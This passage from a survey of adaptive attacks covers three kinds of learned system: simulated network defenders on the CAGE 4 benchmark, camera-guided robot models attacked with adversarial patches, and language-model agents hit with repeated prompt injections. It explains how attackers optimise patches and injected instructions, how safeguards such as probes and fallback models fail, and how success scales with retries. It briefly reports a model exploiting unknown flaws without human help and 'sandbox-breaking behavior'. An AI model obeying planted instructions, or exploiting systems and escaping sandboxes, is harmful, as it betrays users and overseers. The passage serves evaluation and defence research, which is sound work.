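The PPO intruder was a much weaker attacker against HMARL4 than the standard script: the defender scored −315 against the PPO intruder and −941 against the script. An evaluator who used only the PPO intruder would have thought HMARL4 about three times as good as its published test suggested, and might have presented the result as evidence of robustness to a learned attack.

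The PPO intruder trained for 4 million simulator steps, compared with the planner's 1.2 million, but it had to learn from scratch which action to take on which machine, while the planner started from a working script and modified it. The ranking was reversed in CyberWheel, where the PPO intruder lowered the defender's score more than the trained planner did. As with the simulated robots, no attack method was the strongest against every target.

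Averages over training runs can also hide the worst case. Masukawa and colleagues repeated their attack on HMARL3 with the coder limited to one attempt. Two of the three planners trained this way did less damage than the normal version, lowering the score to −646 and −741, but the third lowered it to −1,358. They treat this third run as an unstable outlier, which is reasonable when comparing training methods. However, it matters most to the defender's owner, because a real attacker would use the best planner. The worst-case score of HMARL3 is therefore no higher than about −1,358, although the main table reports −850.

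### An intruder set by hand

In November 2026, Rice, Park and Kwasinski audited the benchmark in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, using the published versions of two defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert (listed as HMARL3 in Trident's results). They also wrote their own intruder, called Wrecker.

Rice and colleagues made Wrecker by changing the standard script's probabilities by hand, so that it gained control of machines faster and spent more of its time causing disruption from those it already controlled. They kept the same list of possible actions and used no training, search or language model.

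| Intruder | KEEP | H-MARL Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Standard script | −187 | −136 |
| Wrecker | −1,116 | −843 |
| Trained Trident planner | −2,084 | −850 |

Both defenders lost about six times as many points to Wrecker as to the standard script. A person made Wrecker by adjusting a table of probabilities, yet it did about as much damage to H-MARL Expert as the planner, which took thousands of practice episodes to train. When Rice and colleagues repeated the test with different random numbers, the defender's average score over six runs was −883 against Wrecker, slightly worse than its −850 against the planner.

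The training still has some use. The planner did far more damage to KEEP than Wrecker did, although the planner attacked a copy of KEEP that Masukawa and colleagues had retrained. Wrecker also came three months after Trident and uses the format that Trident introduced for describing strategies. As with the ring attack in Go, people may be able to build an attack with little effort once someone else has done the demanding search.

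Adding more scripts to a test doesn't necessarily make it harder. Rice and colleagues also ran KEEP against eight other scripts from the Trident project, most of which concentrate on a particular part of the network. Seven did less damage than the standard script, with scores between −99 and −166. The eighth brought the score to −206. An evaluator who tested KEEP against all nine scripts would have found no score below −206, and could still have missed a simple change that brings it to −1,116.

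### Random variation in the scores

KEEP chooses its actions partly at random. The official test fixes the random numbers that generate the networks but not the ones the defender uses, so repeating the test gives different scores. Rice and colleagues ran KEEP repeatedly on the same 100 networks and found that its random choices, and the events that followed from them, accounted for 88.9% of the variation between episodes. Differences between the networks accounted for the rest.

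A score averaged over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 6.3 points. In four runs, identical copies of KEEP differed by up to 14.9 points. The top two entries on the CAGE 4 leaderboard are 4.65 points apart, so if their scores vary as much as KEEP's, their order could be due to chance.

The defender's score also depends on whether it samples its actions or always takes the most probable one. When Rice and colleagues made KEEP always take the most probable action, its score fell from −187 to −552, a larger drop than the PPO intruder had caused. Published results often don't state which setting was used.

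Scores also vary between training runs. Rice and colleagues trained three new copies of KEEP with a partly repaired version of its training program, changing only the random numbers between runs. The copies scored −317, −219 and −190 against the standard script. The result of an attack on one copy may therefore not show how well the same attack would do against another.

### Hidden charges

CAGE 4 deducts one point each time a defender orders a restoration, but the reward tables in its instructions omit this penalty. Against the standard scripted intruder, KEEP orders about 77 restorations per episode, which account for 41% of its lost points. H-MARL Expert orders about 37.

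The simulator also penalises defenders for restorations that never take place. A restoration takes five steps, and the simulator silently discards any order given to an agent that is still busy, but it still applies the penalty if the discarded order was a restoration. Both defenders avoid this by checking whether an agent is free. When Rice and colleagues disabled the check in H-MARL Expert, its score fell from −136 to −282, entirely because of these penalties. The actions carried out on the network were identical at every step of all 100 episodes.

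Such penalties can reverse a comparison. Rice and colleagues added a rule to KEEP that was given the list of machines the intruder controlled and triggered a restoration whenever there was one. The combination scored −520, far worse than KEEP alone. Without the restoration penalties, it would have scored 31 points better than KEEP.

The timing flaw may also have weakened the PPO intruder. The standard script waits for its current action to finish before choosing another. An intruder that picks a new action at every step would have many of its choices discarded and would learn from rewards that those choices did not cause. Masukawa and colleagues don't say whether their PPO intruder waits.

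### Which comparisons survive

Restoration penalties and random variation affect some conclusions much more than others. The table shows these penalties separately from the rest of each score in the audit.

| Intruder and score | KEEP | H-MARL Expert | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard script, full score | −187 | −136 | 51 |
| Standard script, without charges | −110 | −99 | 11 |
| Wrecker, full score | −1,116 | −843 | 273 |
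| Wrecker, without charges | −1,042 | −802 | 240 |

H-MARL Expert's lead against the standard script is too large to be random variation, but about four fifths of it comes from ordering fewer restorations. The remaining 11 points are less than the largest difference between identical copies of KEEP, so the standard test can't show whether H-MARL Expert or KEEP is better at containing the intruder.

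H-MARL Expert's lead is much more secure against Wrecker. Scores vary more under this intruder, with identical copies of KEEP differing by up to 89 points, but the lead is 240 points even without the charges. The trained planner also did less damage to H-MARL Expert than to KEEP. The ranking therefore holds for these two attacks, though an intruder designed to attack H-MARL Expert might reverse it. The planner's one exceptional run also shows that the worst case is lower than either average.

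The collapse of both defenders under Wrecker is beyond doubt, since charges make up less than 7% of either defender's loss. KEEP's collapse under the trained planner is also beyond doubt. It lost nearly 1,900 points more to the planner than to the standard script, and a defender that waits for its agents can be charged for at most 500 restorations, because KEEP has five agents, each restoration takes five steps, and an episode has 500 steps.

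Smaller losses are harder to interpret. The PPO intruder lowered KEEP's score by 109 points, and extra restorations could account for most of that loss. Readers cannot check this because Masukawa and colleagues do not report how many restorations each defender ordered. Rice and colleagues recommend publishing the number of restorations with any CAGE 4 score, along with the exact version of the defender, the random seeds and the intruder.

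### Simulated and real intruders

Every intruder in these tests chooses from a short list of actions. CAGE 4 has nine, including scanning for machines, exploiting a service and disrupting operations. The simulator sets which machines have weaknesses and how likely each action is to succeed. An optimised intruder can find a better order of actions or better targets, but it cannot discover a new kind of weakness. It also cannot falsify the alerts that the defender relies on, which was the main method of the attackers in industrial control.

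Real attackers have never been limited to such a fixed list, and AI models are making it easier to go beyond it. Masukawa and colleagues point to Claude Mythos, a model from Anthropic that found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploited them without human help. In the simulator's terms, an exploit for an unknown flaw is a new action, so such a model can add to the list during an attack. Training a defender on more sequences of the nine known actions would not prepare it for that. None of the defenders in these studies has faced such an intruder.

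Unlike a real intrusion, a simulated one also ends after a fixed number of steps, and the network is then reset. Foley and Highnam cite an estimate that attackers in 2020 spent a median of 24 days inside a network before being detected. An attacker with that much time can wait, watch how the defender responds and try again later. The slow Meander defeated a leading defender just by skipping half of its turns, even though the skipping wasn't a deliberate tactic.

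Hicks and colleagues warn that defenders trained against simplistic or predictable intruders will be brittle and transfer poorly to real networks. They also warn that policies can learn to exploit quirks of a simulator. Intruders can do this too. The CyberWheel intruder that collected points from decoys had found a flaw in the scoring, not in the defender. An evaluator should therefore check that an attack still works on real or realistically emulated machines before concluding that a real network would be at risk.

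Rice and colleagues know of no network defender in everyday use that was trained by reinforcement learning to respond to attacks, so there is no record of real attacks on such a system to compare with the simulated ones.

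## Camera-guided robots and what an attacker can physically place in view

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction in words, such as "put the bottle into the pot", and turns them into robot movements. At each time step, it outputs how far to move and turn the gripper and whether to open or close it. Most of these models learn by imitating recorded demonstrations rather than from rewards, so researchers score them by the share of runs in which the robot completes its task.

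An attacker has to get into the robot's software or wiring to edit the camera images directly, but anyone who can reach the table can put an object in front of the camera. The second attacker is therefore easier to justify as realistic. The object is usually an adversarial patch, a printed square with a pattern optimised to make the model choose wrong movements.

### What four attackers may place and know

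*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who sees only the start of a run. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compares an attacker who has the model's parameters with one who sees only the model's actions. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the attacker puts a patterned ball on the table. In *One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the attacker prepares a patch on one model and uses it against others.

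| Paper | Object placed | Knowledge of the target model | Runs observed while preparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Han and colleagues | One fixed patch | Outputs and some internal information | The first 10 to 40 images of a run |
| Han, Yao and colleagues | One patch that looks like an ordinary picture | Parameters, or only the actions | Images from many runs |
| Yang and colleagues | A ball with a radius of 3 cm | Only the outputs | Complete simulated runs |
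| Liu, Lin and colleagues | A 25 cm square under a chosen object | None, but full access to another model | Recorded demonstrations, none by the target |

None of these attackers may change the instruction, the model or the robot's joint readings. The attacker in *UniTexture* (2026) repaints an object already in the scene rather than adding anything to it.

A patch can have any colors, so the attacker's budget limits its size rather than how much each pixel can change. Han, Yao and colleagues tested patches of different sizes on OpenVLA, a widely studied open model. Patches covering up to 1% of the image had a modest effect. At 2%, the robot failed in 77% of runs, and at 5%, it failed in 99%.

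### Watching only the start of a run

Most of these papers use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four groups of ten tabletop tasks. Wang, Han and colleagues optimised a patch on the first images of a run, then added it to every later image. They compared their method with UADA, a 2025 attack that maximises the error in the robot's movements. The table shows how often OpenVLA failed, averaged over the four groups.

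| Images the attacker saw | New attack | UADA |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59% | 24% |
| 20 | 73% | 42% |
| 30 | 81% | 59% |
| 40 | 81% | 56% |

Seeing more than 30 images did not help, partly because a patch that appears later has less of the run left to disrupt.

For an attacker who sees the whole run, the paper gives no failure rate, only a computing time of 351 to 783 seconds, compared with about 50 seconds for the new attack with 30 images. In the tests by Han, Yao and colleagues, UADA used images from many runs and made OpenVLA fail every time, compared with 59% of the time in this paper. But their version also ran for hours, so more observation explains only part of the difference. The two papers may also count failures differently, since UADA with ten images had a 12% failure rate on the longest tasks in this paper, while Han, Yao and colleagues measured 46% on those tasks with no patch.

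The attack's timing is also unrealistic if taken literally. At 20 steps per second, a common control rate for this benchmark, 30 images cover 1.5 seconds and the longest run lasts 26 seconds. An attacker who needs 50 seconds to compute a patch, and more time to print it, cannot use it in the same run. The result is more relevant to an attacker who watches the robot briefly and comes back when it repeats the task.

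### Parameters, actions or another model

Han, Yao and colleagues also tested an ordinary, unoptimised picture of the same kind to see how much harm any unfamiliar object would do. The table shows how often each model failed in simulation.

| Patch | OpenVLA | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 14.5% |
| Ordinary picture | 39.5% | 20.8% |
| Optimised using only the model's actions | 86.0% | 100% |
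| Optimised using the parameters | 100% | 100% |

Hiding the parameters therefore gave OpenVLA some protection and π0-FAST none. The attacker without parameters used about 200,000 queries per patch. In a test with about 13,000 queries, the failure rate was 49%. With an older black-box method, the rate stayed between 40% and 48% however many of these queries the method used, so an evaluator who tried only that method would have greatly overestimated how much protection hiding the parameters gives.

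Liu, Lin and colleagues assumed an attacker who cannot query the target. They optimised a patch on a model called FastWAM and then used it unchanged against four other models. The table shows the share of tasks completed with one of their two patches. The other patch gave similar results.

| Model | No patch | Random pattern | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (used to make the patch) | 96% | 62% | 33% |
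| LaWAM | 99% | 92% | 37% |
| Cosmos Policy | 99% | 86% | 39% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96% | 88% | 50% |
| π0 | 93% | 76% | 26% |

The patch lowered performance more on π0, which the attacker had never accessed, than on FastWAM. On FastWAM, a random pattern alone caused more than half of the drop, so a test without that comparison would have overstated the effect of optimising the patch.

Other patches transfer less well, so a model that withstands one transferred patch may still fail against another. When Han, Yao and colleagues tested π0-FAST with a patch made by an earlier transfer method, the patch caused failure in 26% of runs, barely more than an ordinary picture did.

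The patch's position mattered as much as its pattern. When Liu, Lin and colleagues moved the same patch from under an object to other parts of the table, LaWAM's success rate rose from 37% to between 81% and 91%. When they put the patch under the second object in six two-object tasks, the five models completed only 7 of 300 runs, but handled the first object correctly in 90% of the failures. A threat model should therefore state where the attacker can put things, and whether they can choose the spot after learning the task.

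### From simulation to real robots

Yang and colleagues printed their ball and tested it on a real two-armed robot. On the same five tasks, the ball lowered π0's success rate from 76% to 37% in simulation and from 60% to 28% on the real robot. The success rate of another model, RDT, fell from 58% to 27% in simulation and from 43% to 18% on the real robot. The researchers describe this as about four fifths of the effect, in percentage points, carrying over to the real robot. But the real robot also did worse without the ball, and as a share of normal success, the loss was slightly larger there (53% for π0 and 59% for RDT) than in simulation (51% and 54%).

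The paper reports no test with a plain ball. But textures from a weakened version of its search lowered success by only 8 to 12 points in simulation, so a ball's presence alone probably explains little of the loss. The number of cameras that can see the ball matters more. In simulation, the ball lowered success by 31 to 40 points when all three cameras could see it and by 14 to 19 when only one could.

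Wang, Han and colleagues placed an 18 cm printed patch facing the camera of a real arm. Over 50 runs per condition, the arm's success rate fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another. Han, Yao and colleagues also made a real arm freeze by showing it a printed patch, but they give no success rate. They also report a 79.3% failure rate for "physical" black-box patches, but the robot in that test was simulated, and "physical" refers to the real-world data behind the model used to make the patches.

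### A patch that stays but cannot respond

A fixed patch is persistent because it is present at every time step, unless the arm blocks the view. But its pattern cannot change in response to the robot, for example to push the robot off course again after it recovers from a wrong movement. The patch is still an adaptive attack if someone optimised it against the model under test, but all the adapting happened before the run.

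An attacker with a screen of the same size could show the same pattern or change it during the run, so the robot's success rate against the best fixed patch is only an upper bound on its success rate against the screen. An attacker could also return between runs to move the patch or print a better one, but these papers do not test an attacker who learns from failed attempts on the real robot.

A patch can do harm even if it is in view only part of the time. In *Detect and Suppress*, Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026) tested this on the model π0.5, which completed 54% of simulated tasks with no patch. Its success rate fell to 47% when the patch appeared three times per run and to 26% when it appeared ten times.

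Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patch Removal*, tested whether a robot recovers once the patch is gone. They edited a patch into simulated images, removed it two seconds after it began to affect the robot's movements, and let the robot continue. The robot completed 36% of the runs, compared with 90% when they instead added errors of the same size in random directions and 87% when the errors were in one constant direction. The patch had led the robot into situations that were unusually hard to recover from in the time left. With a defence that removes patches perfectly but takes two seconds to react, the robot could still fail most runs.

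### Comparing the camera image with the joints

A robot measures the angles of its joints with sensors that do not depend on the camera. A patch can change how the arm looks to the model, but not these measurements. In November 2026, Wang, Li and Xu (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, used this for a defence with four steps:

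1. Use the joint angles, the arm's known shape and the camera's position to calculate where the robot should appear in the image.
2. Use the model's internal image features to estimate where it sees the robot.
3. Measure the mismatch between the two, and raise an alarm if it passes a threshold.
4. After an alarm, hide the parts of the image that contribute most to the mismatch, until it falls below the threshold or the defence reaches a limit on how much it may hide.

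The mismatch plays the same role as the residual in an industrial control loop. It reveals patches because, in Wang, Li and Xu's analysis, some patches make a second robot seem to be present and others make the real one harder to recognise.

A real arm told to put a toy duck in a bowl succeeded in 19 of 20 runs without a patch and 5 of 20 with one. With both the patch and the defence in place, it succeeded in 16 of 20. In simulation, the detector raised false alarms on 1.7% of clean images for OpenVLA and 0.9% for π0.

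These patches were not designed to defeat the detector, and results for other recent defences have the same limitation. In *RECLAIM*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) raised OpenVLA's success under UADA from 0% to 53% and also tested their defence against three other existing attacks. Horiba and colleagues tested their defence only against UADA, the attack they had built it for, and left unseen attacks to future work.

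Wang, Li and Xu went further and optimised new patches against their own defence. They started from UADA and added a penalty, so that the attacker in effect maximises

movement error − λ × penalty,

where λ sets how much the attacker cares about the penalty. In one test, the penalty was the change in the model's features for the parts of the image that show the robot. In the other, the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, and the penalty was the mismatch score itself.

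In both tests, the patch still made the robot fail when λ was small, but it distorted the robot's appearance and the detector could catch it. With a large λ, the patch was harder to detect but did little more damage than random noise.

### How to read an adaptive attack that fails

This is better evidence than a test with old patches. The attack worked when λ was small, so it did not fail because of a programming error. Its gradual weakening also supports the explanation that UADA works by distorting the robot's appearance. But the best patch found gives only an upper bound on the defended robot's worst-case success. How close that bound is to the true value depends on what the attacker could vary and what resources it had.

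| Part of the attack | In the two tests | In a stronger test |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Variants of UADA | Several methods, including patches aimed at objects |
| Balance between damage and stealth | Different fixed values of λ | Most damage possible while staying just below the alarm threshold |
| Position | Not varied | Optimised together with the pattern |
| Target | OpenVLA on one group of simulated tasks | Several models, all task groups and a real arm |
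| Effort | No count of restarts or computing time reported | Many restarts and settings, with the cost reported |
| Persistence | One fixed patch | Patches that come and go, and new ones after each failure |

The effort put into searching for attacks matters because a search can easily miss the best one, as it did with the simulated walking robots. A fixed λ also wastes some of the attacker's effort, because it keeps rewarding a lower mismatch score even after the score is too low to trigger an alarm.

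An attacker who wants the task to fail does not have to avoid detection. On the real arm, the detector caught the patch in all 20 runs, but the robot still failed the task in four of them. A stronger test would optimise the patch against the whole defended system, including the step that hides parts of the image, and count failed tasks. Such a patch might cause the defence to hide the object the robot needs.

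Wang, Li and Xu acknowledge that their defence may miss a patch that changes how the model sees an object but not how it sees the robot. They expect such attacks to transfer poorly, because the attacker may need detailed knowledge of the task. The patch by Liu, Lin and colleagues would be a good test of that expectation, since it disrupts whichever object it lies under and works across tasks and models. It may also change how the model sees the robot, in which case the defence could still catch it.

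The defence also depends on accurate joint readings and an accurate record of the camera's position. A tester can reasonably exclude false joint readings if the attacker can only place objects. A nudge to the camera is harder to exclude, because someone who can reach the table may also be able to reach the camera. In Wang, Li and Xu's simulations, turning the camera by 5 degrees usually produced a clear mismatch without any patch. This helps detect accidental knocks, but it also lets an attacker set off the alarm by moving the camera.

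Another defence, *CertVLA* (2026), offers certified robustness by repeatedly masking parts of the image and checking whether the model's actions agree. According to Wang, Li and Xu, the method has to run the model several times, which adds substantial computation.

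## Language-model agents facing repeated injected instructions

A printed patch on a robot's table stays the same throughout a run, and the attacker has to go back to the table to replace it. An attacker who works with text can try again far more easily, by sending another email or editing a web page.

A language-model agent is a policy whose observations are mostly text. It reads the user's request, then emails, web pages, files and the output of software tools, and after each one chooses an action, such as running a command or sending a message. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in something the agent will read while working for someone else. For example, an agent summarising its user's inbox might read a planted email and forward private messages to a stranger.

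Injected instructions are an attack on the policy's observations. The mailbox itself still works normally, and the harm begins when the agent acts on what it has read. But no perturbation budget fits text well, because changing one word can matter more than changing a thousand others. A threat model should instead specify where the attacker can write and how often. A planted instruction can also give the policy a new goal, which a false thermometer reading cannot do. The user's request and the attacker's text reach the model in the same form, so the agent has to work out whose instructions to follow.

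A jailbreak is a different attack, in which the user tries to make the model break its developer's rules. Some published tests combine jailbreaks with injected instructions.

### Results by number of attempts

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with each Claude model. VentureBeat compared four developers' documents from spring 2026 and found success rates for repeated attempts only in Anthropic's. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score against known attacks in one setting. Google had published no injection results for Gemini 3.x, and Meta used AgentDojo, a public benchmark with 97 tasks.

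Anthropic reported results for Claude Opus 4.5 on attacks that the security firm Gray Swan had gathered from expert testers. Gray Swan kept the attacks that worked on several models and measured success within a given number of attempts. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the success rate was 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. Rates for competing models went as high as 92%.

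The 63% figure probably overstates the danger from instructions hidden in outside data. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic reported a rate of 16.5% within 100 attempts for Opus 4.5, after it and Gray Swan corrected grading errors. The new figure also covers only hidden instructions, while the Opus 4.5 card included a test that combined them with jailbreaks and other attacks by the user.

Other tests use Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human testers. The table shows results without additional safeguards and with extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before acting. In the desktop setting, the agent operates a computer through its graphical interface. The figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 come from Anthropic's card for Opus 5, and for these two models the third column is an average over all attempts.

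| Model | Setting | Success per attempt | Scenarios lost within 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Coding | 0.3% | 10% |
| Opus 4.5 | Desktop, original attacker | 0% | 0% |
| Opus 4.5 | Desktop, stronger attacker | 28.0% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Coding | 0% | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Desktop, stronger attacker | 17.8% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding | 7.03% | 57.5% (23 of 40) |
| Opus 4.8 | Desktop | 7.14% | 50% (7 of 14) |
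| Opus 5 | Coding | 0.56% | 32.5% (13 of 40) |
| Opus 5 | Desktop | 0.54% | 7% (1 of 14) |

Attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded in none of the coding scenarios but in nearly four fifths of the desktop ones, so a single figure for "prompt injection" would mean little. The newer Opus 4.8 did much worse in coding, possibly because the model is weaker or because the attacker was better.

The number of attempts allowed also affects comparisons between models. Single attempts by the stronger desktop attacker succeeded about a third less often against Opus 4.6 than against Opus 4.5, but within 200 attempts the attacker succeeded in the same share of scenarios against both models.

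### Why retrying helps less than the formula predicts

If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.953^10, or 38%, in ten attempts and 99% in 100. The reported rates are lower, especially at 100 attempts.

Differences between targets can explain this. Suppose that each attempt has a 7.5% chance of succeeding against 63% of the targets and no chance against the rest. The average success rate for a single attempt is still 4.7%, but after 100 attempts the attacker has succeeded against nearly all of the vulnerable targets and none of the others.

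| Attempts | Equal targets | Two groups of targets | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 34% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 63% |

The two groups fit the first and last rows by construction, so only the middle row tests the idea. But the effect is general. If each attempt on target i succeeds with probability p_i, the success rate within k attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − p_i)^k over all targets. For k above 1, this rate is always lower when the probabilities differ between targets than when they are all equal with the same mean, because early successes remove the easy targets and leave the hard ones for later attempts.

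The curve could also flatten because attempts on the same target are not independent. An attacker who sends nearly the same text again will often get the same result. The three percentages for Opus 4.5 are not enough to tell these explanations apart, but results for individual scenarios give better evidence.

In the desktop test of Opus 5, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios. If the scenarios had been equally weak, 15 successes would typically have been spread across about nine of them. The success rate was 7.5% in the weak scenario and zero in the others, so the published average of 0.54% describes none of them. An owner whose agent does the kind of work in the weak scenario faces a much higher risk than the average suggests.

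Even if the curve is flat, the remaining targets may be vulnerable. A target that fails on one attempt in 10,000 has only a 1% chance of failing within 100 attempts, so it would look almost the same as an immune one. Its chance of failing within 10,000 attempts is 63%.

### What a run of failures rules out

Suppose an attacker makes n independent attempts with the same success rate p and all of them fail. The probability of this is (1 − p)^n. Setting it equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

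p = 3/n.

If 100 injection attempts all fail, the true success rate is below about 3% with 95% confidence. If 1,000 all fail, it is below about 0.3% at the same confidence.

Anthropic's best-known result with zero successful attacks comes from tests of agents that use a web browser. Opus 5 ran with auto mode, which combines probes that inspect incoming content for planted instructions with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. No attack succeeded in 129 scenarios with ten attempts each. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasts this with OpenAI's admission in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

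If the 1,290 attempts are independent, the upper bound on the attack's success rate is 0.23%. An attack with that rate would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. Attempts within a scenario resemble each other, so counting scenarios instead is more cautious. By that count, up to 2.3% of similar scenarios could have a weakness that ten such attempts would reveal.

The bound covers only attempts like those in the test, so it doesn't limit how often a stronger attacker succeeds. Opus 4.5 with extended thinking withstood every attempt in its first desktop test. All models' success rates within 200 attempts in that test are multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests that it used 14 scenarios, as the later test of Opus 5 did. At 200 attempts per scenario, that would make 2,800 failures and a bound of 0.11%. Gray Swan then built a stronger attacker, which succeeded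 on 28% of single attempts against the same model, more than 250 times the bound.

### A stronger attacker and a weaker fallback

The coding tests of Opus 5 changed even more. Gray Swan had trained the attacker against earlier Claude models and ran it unchanged on Opus 5, so it had not adapted to that model. For the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic repeated the test under conditions closer to those of its products, then added an attacker trained for longer on more varied attacks. All three tests used the same 40 scenarios and allowed 200 attempts at each.

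| Test of Opus 5 with thinking | Attempts that succeed | Scenarios lost | Attempts that succeed, with probes | Scenarios lost, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier attacker, model alone | 0.56% | 13 | 0.18% | 4 |
| Earlier attacker, with fallback | 2.68% | 27 | 0.39% | 11 |
| Stronger attacker, with fallback | 90.93% | 40 | 18.21% | 40 |

The probes stopped about four fifths of the stronger attacker's attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, yet the attacker still beat all 40 scenarios. With probes on Fable 5.1, only 12.8% of attempts succeeded, but they were enough to beat 36 scenarios. A safeguard can greatly reduce successful attacks across many users without protecting one target from someone who keeps trying.

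"Fallback" in the table is another safeguard: when a classifier judges that a request may involve dangerous cybersecurity work, the product passes it to an older model, Opus 4.8. This limits misuse by the user, but Opus 4.8 is easier to hijack. In the test of Fable 5.1 with the stronger attacker, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack was against that model. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself and never followed a planted instruction.

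By the 3/n rule, Fable 5.1's own rate for such requests is below about 0.11%. But this covers only the requests that the classifier let through, and the ones it blocked might have been harder for Fable 5.1 too. An evaluator who tested Fable 5.1 without the classifier would also have missed the weakness that its users faced. Fable 5.2, from November 2026, still falls back to Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, but Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks in early testing. This should reduce users' exposure, but the amount depends on which requests the classifier still blocks.

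A mistake in the test settings had also made Opus 5 look safer. Gray Swan discovered that runs labelled "without thinking" had allowed the model to think. In the published desktop results for those runs, attacks succeeded in 0.39% of attempts and in one scenario. With thinking turned off and the fallback included, they succeeded in 3.57% of attempts and in four scenarios.

### Twelve defences and 500 human testers

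The coding results changed when the attacker improved. Nasr and colleagues tested attacks designed for each of twelve published defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks. The defences used four common techniques, including special prompts and extra training on attacks.

For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work. Their automated attacks used gradients, reinforcement learning or search, and all repeatedly proposed candidates, scored the results and used the scores to improve the next candidates. The researchers checked apparent successes by hand to rule out attacks that had only fooled the scoring program.

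Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but Nasr and colleagues exceeded 90% against most of the defences. For the two prompt-based defences, the rate rose from as low as 1% to more than 95%. Nasr and colleagues also tested RPO, which defends against jailbreaks with an optimised prompt. An attack using reinforcement learning succeeded against it 98% of the time, and a gradient-based attack 96%. RPO's designers had optimised the prompt against automated attacks, but this gave little protection from attacks optimised against the finished prompt.

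They also ran an online competition in which more than 500 human testers found 265 successful attacks against one of the prompt-based defences and 178 against the other. The testers succeeded in every scenario they were given, while the static attack succeeded in none of them.

Human testers matter more for language-model agents than for image classifiers. Simple algorithms find harmful changes to pixels better than any person can, but Nasr and colleagues write that expert humans still routinely beat automated attacks on language models. Automated attacks are slow and expensive and need careful tuning, and a person may succeed where they fail. Human testing is also expensive, and testers differ in skill.

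Nasr and colleagues tested each defence on benchmarks that suited it, so the twelve success rates cannot be used to rank the defences. The rates also do not show how much effort a real attacker would need, because the study set no limit on computation.

### From a competition to a fixed benchmark

Human attacks can also become a static test. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), whose team includes researchers from Gray Swan, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government institutes, describe a public competition in indirect prompt injection. According to Gray Swan, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios over three weeks. An attempt succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user, which happened 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts.

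Gray Swan selected attacks that worked on several models and now runs them against new ones. The table gives results from the first version of this test that Anthropic published, with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and from a larger version with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks.

| Model | First version, 1 attempt | First version, 15 attempts | Larger version, 1 attempt | Larger version, 15 attempts |
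|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | – | – |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5.1 | – | – | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | – | – |

The best result for another developer's model within 15 attempts was 16.5% on the first version (Muse Spark) and 9.2% on the larger one (Gemini 3.7 Flash). Gray Swan tested other developers' models through their public services, which may include safeguards, so the comparison with the Claude models is inexact, but the gap is still large. The rate for Opus 5 more than doubled on the larger version, which added attacks and scenarios and included the fallback.

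Models that were targets in a competition usually do worse on the resulting benchmark, because testers tailored many of the attacks to them. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic leaves those models out to make the comparison fairer, so every remaining score comes from attacks developed against other models. The 1.0% for Fable 5.1 is the success rate of these transferred attacks, and an attacker who worked on Fable 5.1 directly would probably succeed more often.

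*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests what an attacker can achieve by refining attacks against the defended agent. The attacker controls part of a web page and wants the agent to sign in, grant a permission or download a file. They know how the defence works but not its parameters, and get up to ten rounds of feedback. The benchmark has 360 pages, half for agents that see only screenshots and half for agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and fields.

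The attack succeeded about 92% of the time on average against each type of agent, across ten defence configurations for the first and eleven for the second. An attack counted as a success only if the agent completed the harmful action before the defence raised any alarm. Ten rounds with useful feedback were enough, far fewer than the 200 attempts in Anthropic's tests. However, the tests used simplified copies of websites, and the attacker could try again after an alarm.

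### Can a real attacker keep trying?

Anthropic calls its tests deliberately permissive. The attacker practises on the exact scenarios in the test and gets many attempts at each. A real attacker usually does not know how a company has set up its agent, and every failed attempt may reveal the attack. A success rate over 200 attempts does not apply if the company blocks attackers after a few failures.

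A simple calculation shows how much blocking can help. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure leads to a permanent block with probability d. The chance that the attacker ever succeeds is

p / (p + (1 − p)d).

For an attack with p = 0.5%, the results are:

| Chance that a failure leads to a block | Chance that the attacker ever succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1% | 33% |
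| 10% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 1.0% |

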